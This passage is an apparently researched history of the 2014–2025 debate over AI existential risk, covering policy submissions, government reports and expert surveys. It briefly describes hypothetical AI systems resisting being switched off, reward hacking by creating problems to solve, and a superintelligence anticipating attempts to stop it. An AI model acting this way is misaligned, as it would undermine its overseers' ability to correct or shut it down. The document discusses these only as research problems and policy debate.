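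Dietterich and Horvitz also did not accept that an unintelligent machine was safe. They wrote that an autonomous system in control of weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". They were relying on the same distinction between intelligence and autonomy that Etzioni had drawn to argue that a clever machine could be harmless.

They also called for deeper study of how superintelligence might lead to a loss of control, although they judged the risk very small and far in the future and ranked it below the five nearer problems. They shared the premises of the argument from narrowness but did not draw its usual conclusion. Six years earlier, in 2009, both had been members of the panel that suggested outreach to convey how comfortable scientists were.

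### Whether the danger has to be close

All these replies rested partly on the view that general AI was far off. Muehlhauser answered that the case for acting had never assumed it was close. He and Bostrom both expected it later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted research to begin because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades of work and coordination, as managing climate change does.

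If the safety work takes thirty years, someone who waits until general AI is ten years away will finish twenty years late, whether it arrives in 2035 or 2085. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but if there is a one in ten chance that it does so within thirty years, putting off the work means accepting at least a one in ten chance of being unprepared. To answer this argument, a sceptic would have to show that general AI is almost certainly remote, rather than just probably remote, or that the work will be quick, or that nobody can usefully do it yet.

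The last of these is the best reply. Engineers in 1900 could not have done much to make jet airliners safe, and a researcher in 2014 did not know what a general AI would look like. Russell partly agreed, telling GiveWell that the main obstacle was the lack of any technical framework for studying the problem. He proposed sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two and then allowing a few years for the first useful results, an effort small enough to be worth making even if it might yield nothing.

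Muehlhauser was less consistent about experts. He opened his article with a survey of leading AI scientists, which Bostrom had helped to run, to show that they expected general AI this century. He then advised readers not to rely on it too heavily, because these scientists were experts at building things like search engines and military drones, not at long-term forecasting. The reader on LessWrong had said much the same about Hayes, less politely. The point is fair, but it applies to the worried scientists as well as the calm ones. Muehlhauser did conclude that people should distrust confident predictions in both directions.

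### The competing lists

Naam's list appeared in May 2015. He wrote that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, who had joined the other two in expressing concern, were not AI researchers, and he asked what actual AI researchers thought. Naam, a science-fiction novelist who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, said he was not an AI researcher either.

The four people he quoted had different objections. Littman feared that trading programs might crash the economy or that power grids might overreact and shut down, but he called it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up and turn on people. Ng, who that year compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, said that hardly anyone he talked to thought the field was on a path to sentience and consciousness. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, said that most of the people who asked what would stop a superintelligent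 machine from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. Etzioni made his point about autonomy. Naam added that nobody would want to buy a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might ask for a raise.

Much of this is about whether machines will have minds, which was Searle's question. Bostrom's argument requires a machine that pursues a goal effectively, whether or not it feels anything. In the quote Marginal Revolution printed, LeCun described the people asking the question but did not answer it. The list shows that four distinguished researchers were calm, but gives readers little reason to dismiss the risk Bostrom had described.

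Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote a widely read blog, replied within days with a list of his own. He remembered people telling him in about 2007 to come back when anyone besides internet crackpots believed in the danger. When Hawking, Gates and Musk said they did, people asked for real experts in the field instead. So he listed ten living, eminent AI researchers who had made strong statements on the subject, and added Turing and Good. Russell came first. The list also included McAllester, Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, who expected machines that "will not be under our control".

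The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned on the issue, took up the list at once, and Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, called it a comprehensive review. But it wasn't comprehensive, since Alexander had looked for people on one side, just as Naam had on the other. He included anyone who expected either extreme risk or a singularity in the near future. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, qualified because he predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050, though he welcomed this and thought of intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. The list disproves the claim that no real AI researcher took these ideas seriously, but it can't show how many did.

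Alexander thought that the sceptics and the worried camp hardly disagreed. In his account, both said much the same thing, that a few bright people should start on the problem but nobody should panic or ban research. LeCun had agreed elsewhere that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for some thought and precaution. Alexander thought the remaining disagreement was over whether there would be time to prepare once the danger was visible, and he saw little sign that most researchers had considered that there might not be. He may have made the sceptics sound more accommodating than they were, since Hayes had called the whole idea ludicrous, which is hard to read as support for even a modest research programme.

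Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that the warnings came "mostly" from outsiders, which was accurate. Musk, Hawking, Gates and Bostrom did not do AI research, and Muehlhauser ran an institute that most of the field ignored. But Russell, an AI researcher, had signed the first prominent warning of 2014, months before Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. The people who described those worried about AI as outsiders had very often learned or taught the subject from Russell's textbook.

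Opinion inside the field was also shifting. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about this time, Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. This was due to deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed computers several orders of magnitude more powerful than those of the time. Selman did not think the problem of general intelligence had been solved. He cited Etzioni's example of a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam"; a machine could not tell whether the ball or the table was Styrofoam. But he also noted that the field had not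 predicted the advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came.

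## 2016: Professional societies and government reports adopt the distinction

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a five-game match. Researchers had long considered Go a grand challenge, and until shortly before the match the strongest programs had played at an amateur level. That spring the White House began to ask what the government should do about AI, and the arguments made in blogs and magazines in 2014 and 2015 began to appear in official documents.

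On 3 May the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, announced a series of public workshops and a working group of federal agencies. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) followed on 27 June and included safety and control among its topics. Anyone could reply by 22 July, in up to 2,000 words. On 6 September the White House (2016) released all 161 responses, which came from learned societies, companies, think tanks and private citizens.

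### Two societies of AI researchers

AAAI, which had convened the panel of 2008–09, replied to OSTP through its executive council's government relations committee, and Stephen Smith submitted the text. The committee said that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligent AI as Bostrom had described them in his book, and as "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" had since repeated them in the press. It added that successes on narrowly structured problems, such as AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, had given people the false idea that AI systems had general, human-level intelligence. It said the government should not curtail research because of such misperceptions.

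The committee was right about current systems. DeepMind itself told OSTP that AlphaGo could not yet do anything except play Go. But Bostrom had not inferred danger from AlphaGo, which did not exist when he wrote his book. He also conceded in his own response to OSTP that current systems lacked the generality of human intelligence. Some newspaper readers may well have made that mistake, but the committee corrected it in the same paragraph in which it dismissed Bostrom, so an official could easily have concluded that he had made it too.

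The committee also did not say what most AI researchers were supposedly sceptical about, and it cited no survey. The researchers might have thought that superintelligence would never exist, would not exist soon, or would exist and be harmless. These opinions need different evidence and have different consequences for policy.

Elsewhere in its answer, AAAI's committee admitted that AI researchers had not always attended to the risks of errors in high-stakes decisions, and it wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It pointed out that automated systems make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, as trading programs already did in financial markets. It suggested that the government consider limiting the speed of automated systems in some settings. The committee also said, without giving an argument, that losing control of an AI system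 was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Bostrom would have disagreed, because a superintelligence, unlike a runaway drone, might anticipate attempts to stop it. The committee did not repeat the call for deeper study of superintelligence that Dietterich, then AAAI's president, had made with Horvitz the year before.

Sven Koenig replied for the officers and advisers of SIGAI, the ACM's special interest group on AI. They complained that journalists featured "the opinions of celebrity non-experts" and that parts of the public had come to fear superhuman machines. They wrote that most experts agreed that AI worked well only in specialised domains, and that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. This conflates a description of existing systems with a forecast. People who build AI systems are well placed to describe them, but that skill is much weaker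 support for a forecast. Saying that superintelligence was decades away also did little to rebut Bostrom, who told OSTP that AI might not be powerful enough to threaten society for decades.

SIGAI's officers worried that exaggeration would lead people to trust AI too much, use it carelessly and be disappointed, and that the backlash would hurt research. The fear was reasonable, since the field had been through two AI winters. They proposed educating the public and decision makers, and having officials consult AI researchers and their professional organisations, including SIGAI and AAAI, in any decision.

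Both societies also asked for money, and in those passages they described the field differently. AAAI wanted Congress to give the research agencies more funds, and explained that sustained collaboration between disciplines was necessary to achieve systems with "robust common sense reasoning and human-level decision-making expertise". SIGAI listed how to create more broadly capable AI systems among the most important research gaps. When they explained why the public need not worry about safety, the societies described AI as narrow and left out the goal of broader ability. The two descriptions are compatible, as were those of the 1982 National Academy of Sciences panel, which separated basic research from weapons in one argument and joined them in another.

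### The people who were worried

Bostrom wrote for his institute at Oxford and a related centre at Oxford and Cambridge. He said that regulating AI because of long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable". What he wanted was money for research on four problems:

- Scalable oversight: how to make a learning system behave as intended when people can check only a little of what it does.
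- Interruptibility: how to keep a system from resisting when someone tries to switch it off, given that an interruption costs it future reward.
- Reward hacking: how to stop a system from satisfying the letter of its objective in a destructive way, for instance by causing problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them.
- Value learning: how a system could work out what people want from their behaviour, even though people are not perfectly rational.

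Work on any of these can begin before a general AI exists. Bostrom called them "shovel ready" and cited a paper on interruptibility that his institute had written with DeepMind. In 2014 the best reply to the worried camp had been that nobody could usefully start work yet, but that reply was weaker by 2016.

He also responded to the charge that only outsiders were concerned. After mentioning Hawking, Musk and Gates, he named six AI researchers who he said shared the concern, including Russell, DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director of OpenAI. He listed the bodies his group had informally advised, including the British prime minister's office, and, like SIGAI, suggested that the government consult people like himself.

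Two members of MIRI's staff sent responses, parts of which are reprinted in MIRI's blog post *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, repeated his predecessor's point that the danger was a machine that pursued badly chosen goals "all too well", not one that became conscious and rebelled. He too advised against broad regulation. AAAI had told OSTP that the worried commentators came from outside AI, but Soares's colleague Andrew Critch argued that machine learning researchers lacked a skill the problem demanded. People in computer security spend much of their time trying to break their own systems, he argued, whereas people in machine learning tend to build something and see what happens. He thought the machine learning approach was useful for the time being but unsuitable for the final stages of building a superintelligent machine.

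Ian Goodfellow answered for OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found the previous December. Goodfellow was a prominent machine learning researcher, so nobody could dismiss him as a celebrity non-expert. He evidently saw no need to choose between present and future risks. He wrote that over the very long term people would need AI systems that understood their users' values, and that public funding could help researchers address this before serious problems occurred. Most of his answer on safety, however, concerned existing systems. Someone could make a machine classify a photograph of a stop sign as a yield sign by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. An image that fooled one system often fooled others, so an attacker could practise on their own model.

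Like the societies, Boeing distinguished narrow from general AI, and it used the distinction to warn about general AI. Writing for the company, Manuel Beltran called the benefits of narrow AI self-evident but said general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He doubted that general AI was near, but thought it prudent to develop external controls for autonomous machines now. He recalled that a Navy drone had gone astray over Washington in 2010 after its control safeguards failed.

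### An argument against regulation

Business groups and free-market think tanks also used the distinction. The US Chamber of Commerce told OSTP that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, that such misconceptions made reckless regulation more likely, and that existing laws covered AI well. The American Action Forum distinguished task-specific AI from the "strong" AI of films, which it said might never exist, and recommended removing barriers to experiments. The Center for Data Innovation counted both mass unemployment and human extinction among the "alarmist myths" it asked OSTP to help dispel. The Niskanen Center, in a passage that MIRI also reprinted, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science-fiction novels and high-school debate clubs.

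These groups were resisting demands that Bostrom and Soares had not made. Others did want rules, and one of them, Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, argued for them without relying on general AI. He imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI system is told to maximise profit. The system calculates that the company earns slightly more when one party holds the presidency. In five swing states, it then shows users who lean towards the other party more posts from friends who support the first. Toyama thought the only science fiction in this was a single system reaching the conclusion by itself, since an executive could already order the same analysis in 2016. He proposed stricter rules for "active" systems, which change things in the world, than for "passive" ones, which only supply information, and licences for the riskiest. These rules would not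 depend on whether a system was narrow or general, or even on whether it counted as AI.

### The White House report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Ed Felten, a computer scientist then serving as deputy chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report.

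The council's report defines narrow AI as AI for specific applications such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It defines general AI as a notional future system whose behaviour is apparently as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The word "apparently" avoids Searle's question about whether the machine would have a mind. The council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the two, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made little headway. A footnote adds that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so generalising any one of them was infeasible.

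Elsewhere in the report, the council described machine learning as a general approach to solving many different problems, given data about them. DeepMind had told OSTP something similar. AlphaGo played only Go, but its designers had used general-purpose methods, training neural networks first to imitate expert players and then to improve by playing against themselves. A general method can therefore produce a narrow system. The failure of earlier attempts to turn one narrow program into a general one was weaker evidence about methods that learn.

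The council agreed with "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI would not arrive for at least decades. In the supporting footnote, however, it reported that expert predictions ranged from 2030, then fourteen years away, to centuries away, so some experts rejected the supposed consensus. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called human-level general AI very unlikely within twenty years. Yet later in the report the council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought it at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The council fairly called those predictions highly uncertain. It also noted that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than tossing a coin, but it did not apply this to the forecast it had endorsed.

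The council attributed the fear that people might lose control of superintelligent machines to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", without naming anyone. It then described a more positive view "held by many researchers", in which AI systems become safe helpers and teammates. Russell, himself a researcher, also wanted safe helpers, and he worried about how to build them for that reason. The contrast between frightened businessmen and hopeful scientists was milder than AAAI's language, but it gave readers much the same impression that the worry came from outside the field.

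### Whether the same policies are right either way

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

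Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning dominance. If one policy is better than its rivals whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, a government can choose it without estimating how likely the danger is. This was a better argument than most that sceptics had offered, because officials could accept it without settling a dispute among experts. The council recommended research, which several of the worried groups had also requested. Bostrom and MIRI, for example, wanted research and opposed regulation.

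The word "almost" obscures the main disagreement, which was about how much research to fund. Suppose a safety programme costs $50 million, would avert $10 billion of harm if the fears are justified, and is worthless otherwise. It is worth funding if the fears have more than a 0.5% chance of being justified, so the decision depends on that probability. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The council recommended a steady increase in basic and long-term AI research, but that recommendation did not specify an amount for safety.

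The argument also depends on general AI being remote. A government that expected it within five years would have reason to take steps, such as negotiating limits with other countries, that would make no sense if it were fifty years away. The council seems to have understood this, because it recommended watching for signs that general AI was approaching. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three such signs. The first was a single system handling broader and less structured tasks, such as all the routine work of cleaning a house. The second was one method replacing several that had each served a different application. The third was the solution of a specific problem such as transfer learning, so that a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

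The council asked its subcommittee to follow these milestones and report to senior officials, and asked companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one. It warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. This was a weakness in the plan, which relied on companies for early warning.

President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with Wired. He thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks of general intelligence, and said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would "figure it out". He assumed a long interval between the first clear signs of general intelligence and its arrival, as Scott Alexander had found most sceptics did in 2015.

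### How readers took it

MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. Most of the field had ignored the institute a few years earlier, but now a White House document discussed an intelligence explosion and supported research on long-term risks.

In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Alan Bundy (2017), a veteran AI researcher at Edinburgh, praised the council behind the same document for wisely ignoring concerns about the singularity and bringing "a note of sanity" to an over-excited controversy. He complained that the report did not discuss teaching the public the difference between narrow and general AI, which he thought a sensible debate required. Each reader had noticed a different part of a compromise, and "ignoring" is too strong a word for a report that spends several paragraphs on the subject and recommends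 monitoring and research.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016) of the University of Wisconsin objected to a sentence in the report that likens the promise of AI to the effect of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that brains are physical, so engineers will eventually build better ones. He suspected that the officials knew this and had chosen their words to avoid alarming people, but he offered no evidence, and the sentence comes from a passage on social benefits.

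His proposals are stronger evidence against the council's reasoning. Hibbard expected companies to build machines that people would talk to constantly and intimately, and that would learn to steer the opinions of hundreds of millions of users. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to enforce that right by searching for hidden systems much as it searches for nuclear and biological weapons. Few people would support such a programme if they thought AI would stay narrow and modest. So at least one person who took the long-term prospect seriously wanted very different policies because of it.

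### The Stanford study

A month before the White House report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) had gone further. It found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, since nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. The report, on how AI might affect a typical North American city, was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Horvitz had established at Stanford in 2014 as a successor to the AAAI panel. The report's seventeen-member panel included Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

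Their report also makes a much stronger claim: "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Calling something probably impossible is different from calling it remote. If such robots were impossible, there would be nothing to prepare for at any date, and the dispute about timing would be pointless.

In 2019, Russell objected in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the panel gave no arguments or evidence, and asked what could possibly show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compared the panel's claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and he attributed the claim to tribalism. Max Tegmark, the physicist who had written with Russell and Hawking in 2014, had argued in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that intelligence depends on how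 a system processes information, not on what the system is made of, and that no law of physics limits intelligence to the level of the human brain.

Russell and Tegmark have the stronger argument. Machines already outperformed brains at particular tasks, and it would be surprising if the upper limit on general ability happened to lie at the human level. However, Russell read the panel as saying that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. That reading omits the word "probably" and treats a "race of superhuman robots" as meaning any sufficiently capable machine. The panel may have been thinking of films, which the same sentence mentions. If so, it dismissed something Bostrom had never predicted, and its view of his actual predictions is unknown.

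### The Pentagon, Parliament and Brussels

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, mostly on defence, reported to the Pentagon in January 2017 on AI and general AI. Its members wrote that, to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat from AI seemed uninformed at best. They said these claims came from predictions about general AI, a small area of research whose visibility was out of proportion to its size or success, and advised the Pentagon to keep only a modest portfolio in it. They also acknowledged faults in narrow systems, warning that deep neural networks were hard to verify and explain, which matters a great deal in a weapon. When Hawking, a physicist, spoke about AI, sceptics objected to his field. JASON has traditionally drawn many of its members from physics too, but it met with no such objection because it was reporting what it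 took to be the opinion of computer scientists.

In Britain, a select committee of the House of Lords published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The report distinguished narrow from general AI and dealt almost entirely with systems in use or close to it. The committee thought popular culture had led people to picture humanoid robots, some of them murderous, and that this was very far from the mundane reality. The last of its five proposed principles for an AI code was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. That rule covers a simple automated gun as well as a superintelligence, and the committee could adopt it without deciding whether general AI was possible.

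The European Commission's expert group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, had more trouble agreeing. In their draft ethics guidelines of December 2018, the members listed longer-term prospects among critical concerns, but noted that they had not agreed how concerning the listed items were. They kept a short paragraph on the subject in the final version of April 2019. They wrote that AI development was still domain-specific, but that the possible harm was so large, and future developments so uncertain, that the matter called for regular assessment. In a footnote, they added that some people considered general AI and superintelligence long-term concerns, while many others thought them unrealistic.

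All three groups started from the premise that existing AI was narrow, but this premise alone evidently did not determine their policy. JASON used it to recommend spending little on general AI, the Lords used it to decide what to write about, and the European group followed it with advice to keep checking. The European group also reported that experts disagreed, while JASON, like AAAI, reported what most experts thought. Readers who learn that experts disagree have more reason to keep an open mind.

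### Similar wording and actual influence

It is unclear whether the professional societies influenced the governments. AAAI complained in July 2016 that people mistook narrow successes for general intelligence, and in October the White House council called it "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from one task to a much broader range of abilities. The two bodies were in contact. The Computing Community Consortium (2016) reported that it and AAAI had co-sponsored a workshop with OSTP that June, though its themes were cities, the environment, health and public welfare. Kyle Bogosian, a student who attended a separate workshop on safety, told OSTP that many people there, including Felten, feared that alarm in the press could lead to AI research losing support. This is one participant's recollection, but if it is accurate, Felten, a senior official, shared the societies' anxiety before he had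 read their submissions.

This shows that AAAI had an opportunity to influence the report and that officials may have been receptive, but not that anyone in the White House took the argument from AAAI. By 2016 the distinction was common among AI researchers, and officials could have heard it at any of five public workshops or read it in a newspaper. On safety research, the council's recommendations were also closer to what Bostrom, MIRI and OpenAI had requested. Those three had asked for work on long-term safety, which the council recommended, while AAAI had not asked for research on the risks of superintelligence.

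The footnotes are better evidence, since they show at least which sources the drafters had. The council cited the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and the AI100 study as attempts to forecast the future of AI. For estimates of when general AI might arrive, it cited the survey that Bostrom had helped run. Its warning about the poor record of AI forecasts came partly from a paper by MIRI, which was pleased to see it cited.

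## 2016 onward: Surveys used to settle what the experts think

The White House council had cited a survey that Bostrom helped to run, and by then people were publicly arguing about it. The lists that Naam and Alexander drew up in 2015 could not show how common either opinion was. A survey can show that if it puts the right question to the right people. But somebody has to decide who those people are, and several of those who ran surveys on this subject already had firm views about the risk.

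### Müller and Bostrom

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who studies AI, sent out their questionnaire in late 2012 and the first half of 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these would have associated the survey with a particular camp. They instead used "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing. Then they asked respondents to assume that such machines would one day exist and divide 100 per cent among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

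| Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad effect | Extremely bad only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
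| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

Of the 170 answers, 115 came from people at the conferences in the first two rows, which Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The general AI conferences attracted people who wanted the field to return to its original goal, and they unsurprisingly expected success soonest. They also thought catastrophe most likely, which raised the average. The most-cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion. They gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and put the chance of a bad effect at about one in five, so they were less worried than the conference-goers but did not dismiss the risk.

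Only 29 of them answered, though, and those 29 were the leading AI scientists whom Muehlhauser cited in his World Economic Forum article. Those who thought the subject foolish may have been the least likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and the two most-cited authors among them expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group had. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three people are too few to show whether those who didn't reply held different views.

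They also recovered a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. So computer scientists were divided on this question four decades before Musk and Hawking raised it.

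Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to measure perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions. Yet they concluded that the experts' views were "reason enough" to study the effects of superintelligence before it was too late. Etzioni objected to this use of the survey.

### Etzioni's one question

In March 2016 AAAI emailed a survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, members it honours for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. The single question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and it included Bostrom's definition of the term. Of the 80 Fellows who replied (41 per cent), none chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose never.

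Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, presented the article as AI experts answering "the philosopher's predictions".

The last two groups add up to 74 of the 80 Fellows, or 92.5 per cent, who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. It follows that few of them saw a threat only if nothing more than 25 years away is a threat. Etzioni supplied that premise by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The same survey also shows that 60 of the 80, or 75 per cent, expected superintelligence eventually, since they did not answer "never". This doesn't show that they were worried either, because Etzioni had not asked about harm. A Fellow who expected superintelligence to kill everyone in 2045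 and a Fellow who looked forward to it in 2400 would both have chosen "more than 25 years".

Stuart Russell had chosen that answer. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said Russell would be surprised to learn that, by Etzioni's reasoning, he did not believe superintelligent AI was a threat. They suggested the alternative headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI "inevitable", which also slightly overstates the answers. They pointed out that Etzioni's logic would also have people ignore the risks of climate change. Like Muehlhauser, they denied that Bostrom's argument depended on an early date, and they added that Bostrom thought his own survey gave too little weight to late dates.

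Dafoe and Russell were less careful about the evidence on their own side. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers, and that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. They did not say that "more than half" could mean 15 people. Etzioni had more respondents and a better response rate, but Bostrom had asked the more important question, how likely a bad outcome was. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Eminent scientists can badly underestimate what their own field will achieve, as Rutherford did, but they can also overestimate it, as Herbert Simon did in a 1965 prediction.

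Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted his apology. He welcomed their agreement that scientists should assess the risk with data, and said his article had offered unique data. He did not defend the 25-year horizon, and had little reason to, since he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. By that standard, most of the Fellows he surveyed had expected superintelligence within a period over which it was reasonable to think about the danger.

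AAAI polled its own Fellows four months before its committee told the White House, without citing any survey, that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Dafoe had meanwhile helped with a much longer survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists Katja Grace and John Salvatier as organisers and Dafoe as one of three collaborators. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, so they did not have to judge who was eminent. Grace and colleagues reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, extending it to six conferences and journals in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three surveys.

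| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
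| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The third and fourth rows show how much the forecasts depend on wording. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Yet respondents in 2023 put the date for every job 69 years after the date for every task. The format of the question also mattered. The forecast for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they named a year and asked for a probability.

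The extinction questions have a similar fault. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second chance cannot be higher than the first. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The second group probably gave a higher estimate because the more specific scenario was easier to imagine.

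Respondents also disagreed with one another. Scott Alexander noted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that several experts in the 2016 survey were practically certain of general AI by 2035, while others gave it at most a 20 per cent chance by 2100. He concluded that AI researchers were "really unsure", and that people should stop saying no serious researcher expected human-level AI before 2050.

The 5 per cent figure in the table made headlines in January 2024, and some researchers objected. Dietterich, who with Horvitz had called in 2015 for deeper study of superintelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. That assumption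 can raise the estimate. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5 per cent chance of disaster if they do, would put the overall chance of disaster at 2.5 per cent. But the separate questions about extinction did not include the assumption, and the answers were no lower.

Others distrusted the organisers. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noticed that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer emails from strangers asking her for more work, and she suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were overrepresented among the respondents.

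Grace, who led the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid people to take part, so worried people had little chance to select themselves. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few unconcerned people can have quit when extinction came up. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also 5 per cent, so committed worriers cannot have produced the result.

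This is a good defence of the sample, but it makes the estimate less authoritative. If people who have barely considered a question give the same median answer as everybody else, the answer may depend little on expertise, and may just be what educated people say when asked for the probability of something unlikely but not absurd. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment on the wording of such questions. Among members of the public who gave the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. Among those who gave it as odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues cite the same experiment, and suggest that researchers with quantitative training may be less susceptible to this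 effect.

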